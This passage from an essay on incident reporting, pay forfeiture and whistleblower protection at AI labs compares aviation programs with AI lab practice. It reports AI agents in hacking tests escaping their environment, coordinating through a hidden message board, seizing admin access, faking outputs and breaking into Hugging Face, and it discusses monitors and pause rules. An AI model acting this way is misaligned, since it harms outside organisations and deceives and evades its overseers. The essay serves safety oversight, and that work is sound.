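The gap in ASAP is a serious problem for forfeiture because reporting a mistake may not protect the reporter's pay. Suppose a lab adopts the airline's terms, and an engineer reports on Monday that she skipped a test. On Thursday, a routine review of the logs finds the same omission. If her report did not prompt the review, the lab may cut her pay based on the logs, just as it could have if she had said nothing.

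Under the airline's terms, reporting neither raises nor lowers her expected loss, so even a little embarrassment is enough to keep her quiet. The NASA system handles this case better because its waiver applies when the regulator has found the breach by other means. An employer that wants reports about events its own systems may also detect would have to offer a similar waiver.

Neither American program mentions pay, so a company that withheld a discretionary bonus might say that it was rewarding good performance and not disciplining anyone. Either side can leave an ASAP agreement at any time, but the FAA's standard agreement requires the committee to handle earlier reports under the old terms. A similar promise would be valuable to staff whose shares take years to vest.

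### European law binds employers too

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers both mandatory and voluntary reports by aviation staff. Article 16 forbids employers to subject staff who write a report, or who are mentioned in one, to "any prejudice" on the basis of what the reporter disclosed. The article does not mention pay, but the wording seems broad enough to cover a cancelled bonus or forfeited shares.

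Article 16 also allows only the staff who handle reports to see the names, unless someone else absolutely needs them to investigate the event. National databases must contain no personal details. Every organization must adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting its staff's representatives. Each country must designate a body to which employees can complain if their employer breaks the rules, and must set penalties for breaches. An American pilot with a similar complaint would usually have to rely on the airline's agreement with the union.

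The protection has two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. The second exception sets a high bar and is probably close to what David Marx means by recklessness. The version that still applies in Britain, *Protection of the information source*, keeps the ban on prejudice by employers.

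The American programs exclude far more conduct than this. Anyone who knowingly breaks a rule loses protection, even if the shortcut is customary and the person sees no danger in it. The only exception is a narrow one for emergencies in flight. The table applies each set of terms to the three AI lab lapses from the section on just culture, with the lab replacing the airline and an imaginary regulator replacing the FAA.

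| Lapse | NASA's system | Airline program | EU Article 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer mistypes a setting and switches off a monitor | Regulator waives the penalty if she reports within 10 days | Committee accepts the report | Lab may not penalize her on the basis of the report |
| Team knowingly skips an evaluation, as other teams do | No waiver, because the breach was deliberate | Committee excludes the report, but the lab may not use it for discipline | Probably protected, unless the disregard of risk was severe and obvious |
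| Researcher changes a failing score to a pass | No waiver | Committee excludes the report, and the lab may use it as evidence | No protection if this is wilful misconduct |

The systems agree about the first and last cases. Marx warned that such exclusions would keep customary shortcuts hidden. The skipped evaluation is one of these shortcuts, and the team has little reason to mention it under the American terms. The European rule is a better model for these cases, though staff would have to guess how a company or a court would interpret "severe".

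Even Article 16 does not fully protect people who report their mistakes. It bans only penalties based on information from the report, so an employer with independent evidence may still be able to penalize them. Article 16 also leaves national criminal law in place. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, prosecutors used a public accident-investigation report to charge an air traffic controller in 2014. A court acquitted the controller in 2016, but the prosecution appealed and a higher court ruled against the controller in December 2018, according to SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library.

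### What happened to reporting in Denmark and the Netherlands

The best-known evidence that protection affects how much people report comes from two European cases. In the first, Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose the contents of its incident reports in 1997 under a freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007).

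The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. According to Denmark's paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, the change barred the state from prosecuting people on the basis of their reports and made it illegal for the authorities to disclose those reports. After two years, Denmark saw "a clear improvement in reporting".

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from immunity. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that the same law also made reporting compulsory and made it an offense to breach a reporter's confidentiality. Either change could also have increased the number of reports. Reports had fallen earlier after confidentiality was lost, so restoring it may account for much of the recovery.

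In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports fell by 50% over the years of the proceedings, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*. The head of Dutch air traffic control later told a workshop, "We are still suffering because of it," the journalist Julian Moxon reported.

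The Dutch responded by having a judge, advised by a panel of people in the industry, decide whether a prosecutor could proceed with a case against staff. Dutch air traffic control has used a judicial agreement of this kind since January 2007, according to SKYbrary.

Reports halved in both Denmark and the Netherlands, although nobody had paid a fine or gone to prison. Danish staff had lost their confidentiality, and Dutch controllers had watched colleagues go through years of legal proceedings. A lab might also receive fewer reports if it conducted a long, public investigation, even if it decided not to cut anyone's pay. A promise to waive forfeiture would not address the fear of being investigated.

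But both cases are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. The published accounts give round percentages without the underlying counts, and they come mostly from aviation bodies that favor protection. The cases concern publicity and criminal law, so they cannot show how staff would respond to a loss of pay. The timing still makes it likely that changes in protection caused the changes in reporting, especially since the figures moved in both directions in Denmark.

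### Whether more reports made flying safer

American airline programs have grown greatly. In January 2009, 73 airlines had 172 agreements under ASAP. AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* gives later FAA figures of more than 900 agreements and over 100,000 reports a year. This growth shows that companies and their staff find the terms acceptable, but it doesn't show what share of mistakes they report or whether the reports prevent accidents.

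The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) credits such programs with contributing significantly to the country's safety record. According to Searle's *The Safety Paradox* (2026), airlines worldwide had one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025, a drop of about 65% in the accident rate. But aircraft, training and air traffic control presumably improved over the same twenty years, and the FAA has an interest in praising its own programs.

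European air traffic control evidently became safer without better reporting. After two fatal collisions in 2001 and 2002, safety there improved in every respect except the rate of reporting, according to an independent study that FlightGlobal describes. The improvements included closer compliance with safety rules. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, blamed the poor reporting on a lack of just-culture protection in most countries. Better reporting might have made air traffic control safer still, but the study could not show that.

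An organization can also collect reports without learning much from them. The Office of Inspector General found that one airline's staff had filed 310 reports in a single quarter, but the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements from them. The same problems, such as missed checklist items, appeared quarter after quarter. The FAA had not combined the airlines' reports to look for national trends. These findings date from 2009, but they suggest that a lab could reward people for reporting and still fail to use most of what they report.

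Reports may also be least informative about the most important mistakes. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analyzed 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that they offered especially few opportunities to learn from incidents caused by poor decisions. Confidential reports contained more about underlying causes. If AI researchers resemble pilots in this respect, a lab should expect fuller accounts of a mistyped command than of a poor decision to release a model.

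### How far the analogy with AI labs holds

Aviation can learn from small errors because it repeats the same activity often. With about 45,000 flights a day in the United States, a fault that affects one flight in 100,000 will appear about three times a week. Reports can reveal the pattern well before a crash. A lab might carry out only a few large training runs a year, each with a new model and new methods, so the same fault could appear once or never. By the time a lab had collected enough reports to see a trend, it might have replaced the system.

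Much of the work at a lab is repetitive, however. Engineers grant access, change monitoring settings and start automated jobs every day, and errors in these tasks should follow patterns as errors in flying do. The case for copying aviation is strong for this work but weaker for judgments about an unfamiliar model, where a lab would have only a single report to learn from.

A second difference is that aviation's protections depend on a regulator that can end a pilot's career. Pilots value the FAA's waiver because the FAA can suspend their licenses, and they trust NASA because it is a separate agency. AI engineers need no license, and their employer decides on any forfeiture. A lab that copied the airline committee would have no regulator to take the FAA's place, and most labs have no union comparable to a pilots' association. Proposals for reporting AI incidents to governments could eventually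 create an outside recipient for reports, but a regulator's promise of immunity would not by itself bind the employer.

Small airlines can join ASAP through shared outside organizations, such as the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which supply staff and help run the program. Several AI labs could presumably share an organization like this. They might resist because a useful report could reveal an unreleased model's abilities or a weakness in a lab's security, whereas airlines have fewer secrets about how they fly.

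De-identification is much harder at a lab. Hundreds of crews might have descended too low near Las Vegas, so NASA can describe the event without exposing anyone. At a lab, perhaps four people worked on a given evaluation in a given week, and their colleagues know who they are. Removing enough detail to hide them would often remove the lesson too. Aviation has also lost useful detail. To win the industry's support in the 1970s, the FAA agreed that the database would leave out the airline and the make and model of aircraft, which must have made it harder to find faults in one type of plane.

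Full anonymity would also make it harder to ask reporters follow-up questions. In 1979 NASA's analysts needed to call back about 16% of reporters for more information, and they reached roughly 70% of those. A lab with unusual and complicated incidents would probably need to ask questions more often. The airline program and Article 16 are better models for a small team, because they allow someone to know who reported but restrict what that person may do with the information.

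Pilots also have a stronger personal interest in safety than engineers do, because they are on the aircraft. The promise of protection is therefore more important at a lab, but it might produce fewer reports than it did in aviation. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that people's use of voluntary reporting depends on whether they believe it will lead to a meaningful response. If an engineer has seen her lab fix a confusing setting after someone reported it, she has a reason to file reports that does not depend on her pay.

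## How AI labs have treated staff after errors and warnings

Nobody outside the labs knows how many mistakes their staff report or hide. The best public evidence comes from a few cases in which other employees could see how a company treated people who had made a mistake, raised a warning or resigned. An employee deciding whether to report her own mistake will probably judge her employer partly by how it handled such cases.

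### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from saying it existed, according to Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

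Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained similar terms. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company.

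A company can silence departing staff by threatening to take back their vested equity, even if it never does. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in vested equity and sees a 5% chance that the company would take it if she refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Refusing would cost her $100,000 on average, so she will sign unless the freedom to criticize is worth more to her than that. If everyone signs, the company can truthfully say it has never taken back anyone's equity. A forfeiture rule for safety lapses could likewise discourage reports for years without anyone losing pay, and the lab might wrongly conclude that the rule was harmless because it had never applied it.

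The exit terms also make later promises, including any promise of immunity, harder to believe. OpenAI's staff had assumed that vested equity was theirs, then learned that the company had claimed the power to take it away. They now have good reason to check the equity documents before relying on an executive's assurance.

### Blaming an employee in public

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company attributed the leak to human error in packaging a release. Boris Cherny, who heads the product, wrote that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and pointed to process, culture and infrastructure instead.

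Anthropic lost little by being lenient, because the leak was already public and the company didn't need anyone to come forward. Any benefit from the remark will come when someone makes a mistake that outsiders can't see. Taken literally, "never" would excuse even someone who leaked the code on purpose, which a just culture would not, but Cherny was presumably talking about accidents. A manager's public remark also binds a company much less than a written policy. The leak mainly hurt Anthropic itself, so it is a poor guide to how the company would treat an engineer whose mistake had harmed outsiders.

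Meta was less forgiving when one of its engineers followed bad advice that an AI agent had posted in answer to a question on an internal discussion thread. Futurism's *Panic Stations* quotes a statement to The Verge, apparently from Meta. According to the statement, the agent had done nothing except answer, and the incident would not have happened if the engineer had "known better" or made other checks. The statement did not name the engineer, but colleagues who had seen the thread would have known who it was.

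xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in February 2025. Users had discovered that its chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In a company of that size, the description would have been enough for many colleagues to identify the person.

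Neither company is known to have cut the employee's pay. But public blame makes reporting more embarrassing, even for staff who are immune from forfeiture. Public blame also distracts from the cause. If one employee could change Grok's instructions without a second person's approval, others could too. Another unauthorized change followed in May 2025, and this time xAI said it would stop staff from altering the instructions without review.

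### The warnings OpenAI missed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs more than six weeks earlier. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
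|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet against the rules | OpenAI has not said whom the team told |
| June 27 | After a security alert, responders found that agents in a hacking test were using the message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | Staff rebuilt the service and closed the security holes they knew of, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or grasp its significance |
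| July 7 | | Staff resumed the hacking tests, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led investigators to connect the agents with the break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made the incident public |

On July 5, other people at the company already knew much of what the leaders did not. The responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. This was a failure to escalate, because the information did not reach the people who could have acted on all of it.

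OpenAI largely accepts this. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used "should have" instead. The people running the hacking test may have known least, since Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring systems failed to alert them to what their agents were doing.

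Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone kept quiet for fear of a penalty, but the record is not well suited to showing whether anyone did. OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of what its staff did. The independent investigators, from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an agreement with OpenAI that covered only the agents' behavior, mostly during the week of July 7 to 13 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They did not examine how well the company had investigated itself, and the May and June sightings fell outside the period they covered.

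The most useful missing detail is what the team that saw the message board in May did next. Its members may not have realized how serious it was, or they may have told someone who had no clear duty to act. They may also have worried that a report would delay the research or that they would get the blame. Better escalation rules would help with the first two problems, but only a change in how the company treats its staff would help with the last two.

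Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by Business Standard. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Outside security researchers who had found flaws in OpenAI's systems told the Times that the company initially disregarded them too.

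A lab that ignores a warning can discourage later ones, even if nobody suffers for speaking up. The engineer who would give up $20,000 to see a fault corrected has less reason to report it if she doubts the lab will act. If she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that it will, a report is worth $5,000 to her, and even a small fear of losing pay or status could outweigh that.

It is hard to see how a forfeiture rule for engineers would have helped in June. The on-call staff had traced the activity to a test in which the agents were supposed to be hacking, so the activity probably looked less alarming then than it does now. The threat of losing pay might have led them to stop the test, but it might also have led them to record less of what they found. If the Times describes the emails accurately, the executives would be better candidates for a penalty, because they had been warned and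 chose to keep to the schedule. A fair reviewer would still need to establish whether the emails described a danger like the one that followed.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has since added a protocol for misbehaving models to its plan for handling safety incidents. The protocol will define which behavior staff must escalate and how serious each kind is. Examples include attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorized communication between agents. The protocol applies whether an employee or an automated monitor notices the behavior. It will also specify which teams must respond and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

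OpenAI has also extended its automated monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. The monitoring is now mandatory whenever the company trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

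The 30-minute rule may matter more than the extra monitoring. In June, a monitor raised an alert and people investigated, but they saw no need to stop the test. Under the new rule, responders need a reason to let a test continue. That should make it easier for a junior employee to interrupt an expensive run, because she can say she was following the rule. The rule would probably have applied in June if the company had classed the alert as severe, since the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

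OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of problem. Employees will still notice things that monitors miss. OpenAI does not mention, in its description of the protocol, any protection for people who report their own mistakes or who pause a run that turns out to have been harmless.

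### What other labs disclosed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The company began the review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and published its findings a week later.

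The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the test environment left the connection open. Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In such a culture, a company looks for the cause of a failure and fixes it, without looking for a culprit. The approach probably helped the two companies share information, since neither had to defend itself before the facts were clear.

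A company can also give a useful account of staff errors without exposing anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits, without blaming any individual, that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer than they should have been. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and expects the teams that build the tasks to help make the warnings more accurate. If it had fined the reviewers, they might have started to uphold every doubtful warning, and Anthropic might have learned less about why they had found so many unconvincing.

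Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being impossible to complete or easy to cheat on, and asked the people who had built them to test and repair them during the pause. Because every repaired task had to pass a fresh review, having a task flagged would have carried little stigma. A lab could use the same method to find other hidden errors.

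In early August, Meta announced a similar incident from its own security testing (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Google has also reported one, according to *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times story. Once one company has admitted to a problem, others seem to find it easier to look for the same problem and admit to it. Colleagues on the same team may well influence each other similarly.

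OpenAI went public about Hugging Face a day after making the connection. But *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said nothing for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki to coordinate. Executives who delay disclosing bad news about the company are not well placed to ask engineers to report their own mistakes immediately.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

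Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. OpenAI accused all three of mishandling sensitive information and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). By October 9, it had not said publicly what any of them had done.

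In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within the company's working norms. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while Korbak worked on it. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

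Wang's case is the closest public example of someone losing a job at an AI lab after a self-report. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

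If that account is complete, the click was an honest error that a badly configured system had made likely, and reporting it was what a lab should want staff to do. Aviation's protected programs would normally cover a comparable mistake. But OpenAI says it found several violations among the three, and it may have evidence that it hasn't published, perhaps for legal or privacy reasons, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

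Her former colleagues may not be able to tell either, and their decisions about whether to report will depend partly on what they believe happened. They would also lose their unvested equity if dismissed, so even a slightly greater fear of dismissal could outweigh a promise of immunity from forfeiture. An employer that can't fully explain a dismissal could at least say whether the person's report played any part in it.

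The letter says that the company's handling of the dismissals has left former colleagues "afraid to speak" and unsure which conduct is still acceptable. The claim is serious, but the people making it no longer work at the company, have a strong interest in the dispute, and offer no survey or count of reports to support it. The letter also says that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favor of pacing the development of advanced AI, so open dissent was evidently common before the dismissals. A sharp drop in signatures on the next such petition would be some evidence of fear.

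In the letter, the fired employees also complain about procedure. They had heard rumors that OpenAI suspected them of sharing a memo meant for the board, but say that nobody at the company raised this with them, so they could not respond. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI denies punishing them for being outspoken and says it has not abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

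A clear rule on outside contacts would help both OpenAI and its staff. A researcher who discusses an unreleased model with an outsider may reveal some of the lab's legitimate secrets, even while doing useful safety work. Pilots who report to NASA have a defined channel and know in advance what it protects. Without something similar, cautious employees will tell outside evaluators as little as possible, and the evaluations will be worse.

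### How AI labs differ from other workplaces

Few employers could check their past as thoroughly as Anthropic did after finding a fourth incident in its hacking tests. It searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

But logs raise the chance of detection only if someone reads them. The first of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, a delay that members of Congress complained about in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. An engineer who left a connection open that April might have put her chance of being caught at 5%. By late July, when the company was searching every relevant transcript, she was close to certain to be caught. Unless staff expect the lab to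 search old logs regularly, they will probably judge their risk of being caught by how rarely anyone checks today.

Logs are also more useful for finding out what a model did than why people acted as they did. A transcript can show the minute at which an agent reached the internet, but it won't show why a reviewer dismissed a warning or what the team that saw the message board in May thought of it. A lab still depends on its staff to explain this.

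They can also mislead an investigator about who did something. Greenblatt reports that over 7% of the agent transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained false outputs that the agents had deliberately produced. The fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators did not see any agent succeed in altering the original records. But many of OpenAI's automated jobs shared a single login, and its staff later had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Before cutting an engineer's pay for an action logged under her name, a lab would have to rule out that an agent had taken it.

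The Hugging Face incident illustrates how little de-identification can protect people who report problems in a small team. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so any report about that model in June could have come from only a few people. OpenAI's published account refers to "an internal team" and "on-call response staff", which hides who they are from the public but surely not from their colleagues.

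AI agents now write most of the code at leading labs, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for an error. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow process, and it removes a safety check to do so. A second agent reviews the change and finds no problem, and the engineer approves it along with forty others that day. Most of her colleagues would probably have missed it too, so she passes the substitution test. But if everyone approves code at that speed, everyone passes the test, and no one is responsible for what the agents write. The manager who decided that one person could check forty changes a day is more responsible for the error than she is.

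Some errors had no single author even before AI agents wrote most of the code. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach models to hide their reasoning. It traced the problem to several faulty settings and found other faults in code that had become messy over the years. A pay committee that wanted to penalize one person would have had to choose almost arbitrarily.

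Agents could also make mistakes easier to report, because it is less embarrassing to write that an agent switched off a monitor than to admit doing it oneself. A lab could gather many useful reports this way. Meta's response to the engineer who trusted an agent's advice threatens that advantage. Reporting an agent's error becomes as risky as reporting one's own if a lab holds people fully responsible for everything their agents do. But if it never holds them responsible, they can blame an agent for a shortcut they chose themselves, although the logs will usually contain the instructions they gave it.

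## What reporting and anti-retaliation rules require of AI labs

If an AI lab cut an engineer's pay after she reported her own mistake, she might be able to sue, depending on where she works, her job and what she reported. The relevant American laws are new. California's took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois start to apply on January 1, 2027. Legislators wrote them to protect whistleblowers and keep governments informed about serious dangers, and gave little thought to pay penalties or near misses.

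### What California makes labs report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
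- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior do not count.

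The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report only has to give the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to explain the cause or name anyone.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The average Anthropic employee holds more than 40 times that maximum in equity.

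Only the fourth category can include a near miss, because the other three require harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. The law's wording suggests this was because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the fourth category would have applied. OpenAI's agents had evaded its controls, and some had deliberately produced false outputs. But the state would have had to find that the agents deceived OpenAI in order to defeat its controls, and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could also have argued that a hacking test is designed to elicit such behavior, although the company had not set out to test whether the agents would escape.

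OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. Because of the word "could", the proposal might cover some near misses. A lab would still not have to report that an engineer had switched off a monitor for six hours if this had no effect on another company.

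Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in 2025. They treat as separate design choices whether a system covers events that did no harm, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether reporters stay anonymous. California's SB 53 makes reporting compulsory for companies but limits it almost entirely to serious harm. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, but the state has no confidential channel for near misses like the one NASA runs for pilots. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

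### Whom California protects

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not retaliate against them for giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who counts as a covered employee.

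Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It covers reports to the government or inside the company, as Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) sets out. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe someone has broken a law or regulation. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees a danger that breaks no law therefore has little protection.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained about this gap in a 2024 open letter. SB 53 closes it only for covered employees who report to the people on its list. The law does not cover public criticism of the kind Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to be free to make.

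Most self-reports of near misses probably fall outside both laws. The engineer who mistyped a setting and switched off a monitor has no reason to think she created a catastrophic risk, and a mistake like hers is not usually a violation of SB 53. If the lab cut her pay for reporting it, she might have no claim.

This changes if the lab had publicly promised to keep such monitors running. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Departing from the framework is a violation, so the law protects a covered employee who reports it. METR (2026), comparing the state and European laws, likewise gives breaches of a developer's published safety policy as an example of what any California employee may report. The law therefore protects more employee reports when a lab's framework is more specific, which may also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

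A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

The monthly update may be the most useful part for someone who doubts that a report will lead to anything. Anonymity offers less protection in a small team. The wording also leaves a small gap, because anyone with a good-faith belief may use the channel, but the ban on retaliation only covers people with reasonable cause for their belief, which is a stricter test.

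### When a pay cut counts as retaliation

A covered employee who sues over a pay cut must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The lab must then meet a considerably higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have cut her pay for "legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had never made the report.

A lab that cut someone's pay for a report that embarrassed the company would clearly lose a retaliation claim. The difficult case is an engineer who reports that she skipped an evaluation required by the lab's framework, when the lab's rules make anyone who does so forfeit pay. SB 53 does not exclude people who took part in the violation they report, so her report qualifies for protection, but the law does not give her immunity for the violation itself.

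The result depends on what a court thinks would have happened if she had kept quiet. If nobody else knew about the skipped evaluation, the lab would not have found out or cut her pay, so on that reading the lab loses. The lab would reply that it is penalizing the skipped evaluation, that her report only revealed it, and that it would have imposed the same penalty however it had found out.

The first reading fits the words of the statute better, and it would make her protection depend on how likely the lab was to discover the lapse without her report. With a 5% chance of discovery, the lab could not prove that it would have caught her anyway. Even a 60% chance would probably fall short of clear and convincing evidence. If a scheduled log review was certain to find the omission the following week, the lab would have a good defense. Self-reporters would be best protected when they report the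 lapses that are hardest to detect, which are also the ones for which, by the reporting arithmetic, a lab needs to offer almost full immunity.

A 2016 federal appeals court decision, Koziara v. BNSF Railway, supports the second reading. A track foreman reported an injury, and the company's inquiries revealed that he had taken some railroad ties, so it fired him. A jury sided with him under a federal railroad law with a similar two-step test, but the appeals court overturned the verdict because the report had only started the chain of events that exposed the theft. That ruling does not bind California's courts when they interpret SB 53. A theft is also easier to separate from an injury report than a skipped test is from a confession to skipping it.

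Under California's general whistleblower law, a report can count as a disclosure even if the employer already knew about the problem. The California Supreme Court held this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, a 2023 case about a worker who complained to her employer over unpaid wages. An engineer who reports an omission that the log reviewers have already found can therefore still be protected, although the lab will find it easier to show an independent reason for the penalty.

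The lab's consistency in penalizing lapses would matter a lot in such a case. If the lab had found ten skipped evaluations in its logs, penalized nobody and then cut the pay of the one engineer who came forward, it would struggle to prove that her report didn't affect the decision. The researcher who changed a failing score to a pass would have a much weaker claim after confessing, because the lab could probably show that it penalizes falsification however it comes to light. But even he might win on the literal reading of the law if nobody else could have discovered the falsification.

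SB 53 also allows a court to block a penalty while the case continues if it is shown reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the rule. The judge must consider whether the penalty would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The power to block a penalty is especially useful against malus, which a lab can otherwise carry out by not delivering the shares. The court can also order the lab to pay the employee's legal fees if she wins.

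If an employee reports that she skipped a test, her report does not protect a colleague she names in it, because he disclosed nothing himself. SB 53 has no equivalent of the European aviation rule that covers people mentioned in a report. If three people watched her skip the test, each would have to make their own report to be protected.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The table compares California's rules with the others that apply to leading labs, based on the state laws and METR's comparison.

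| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
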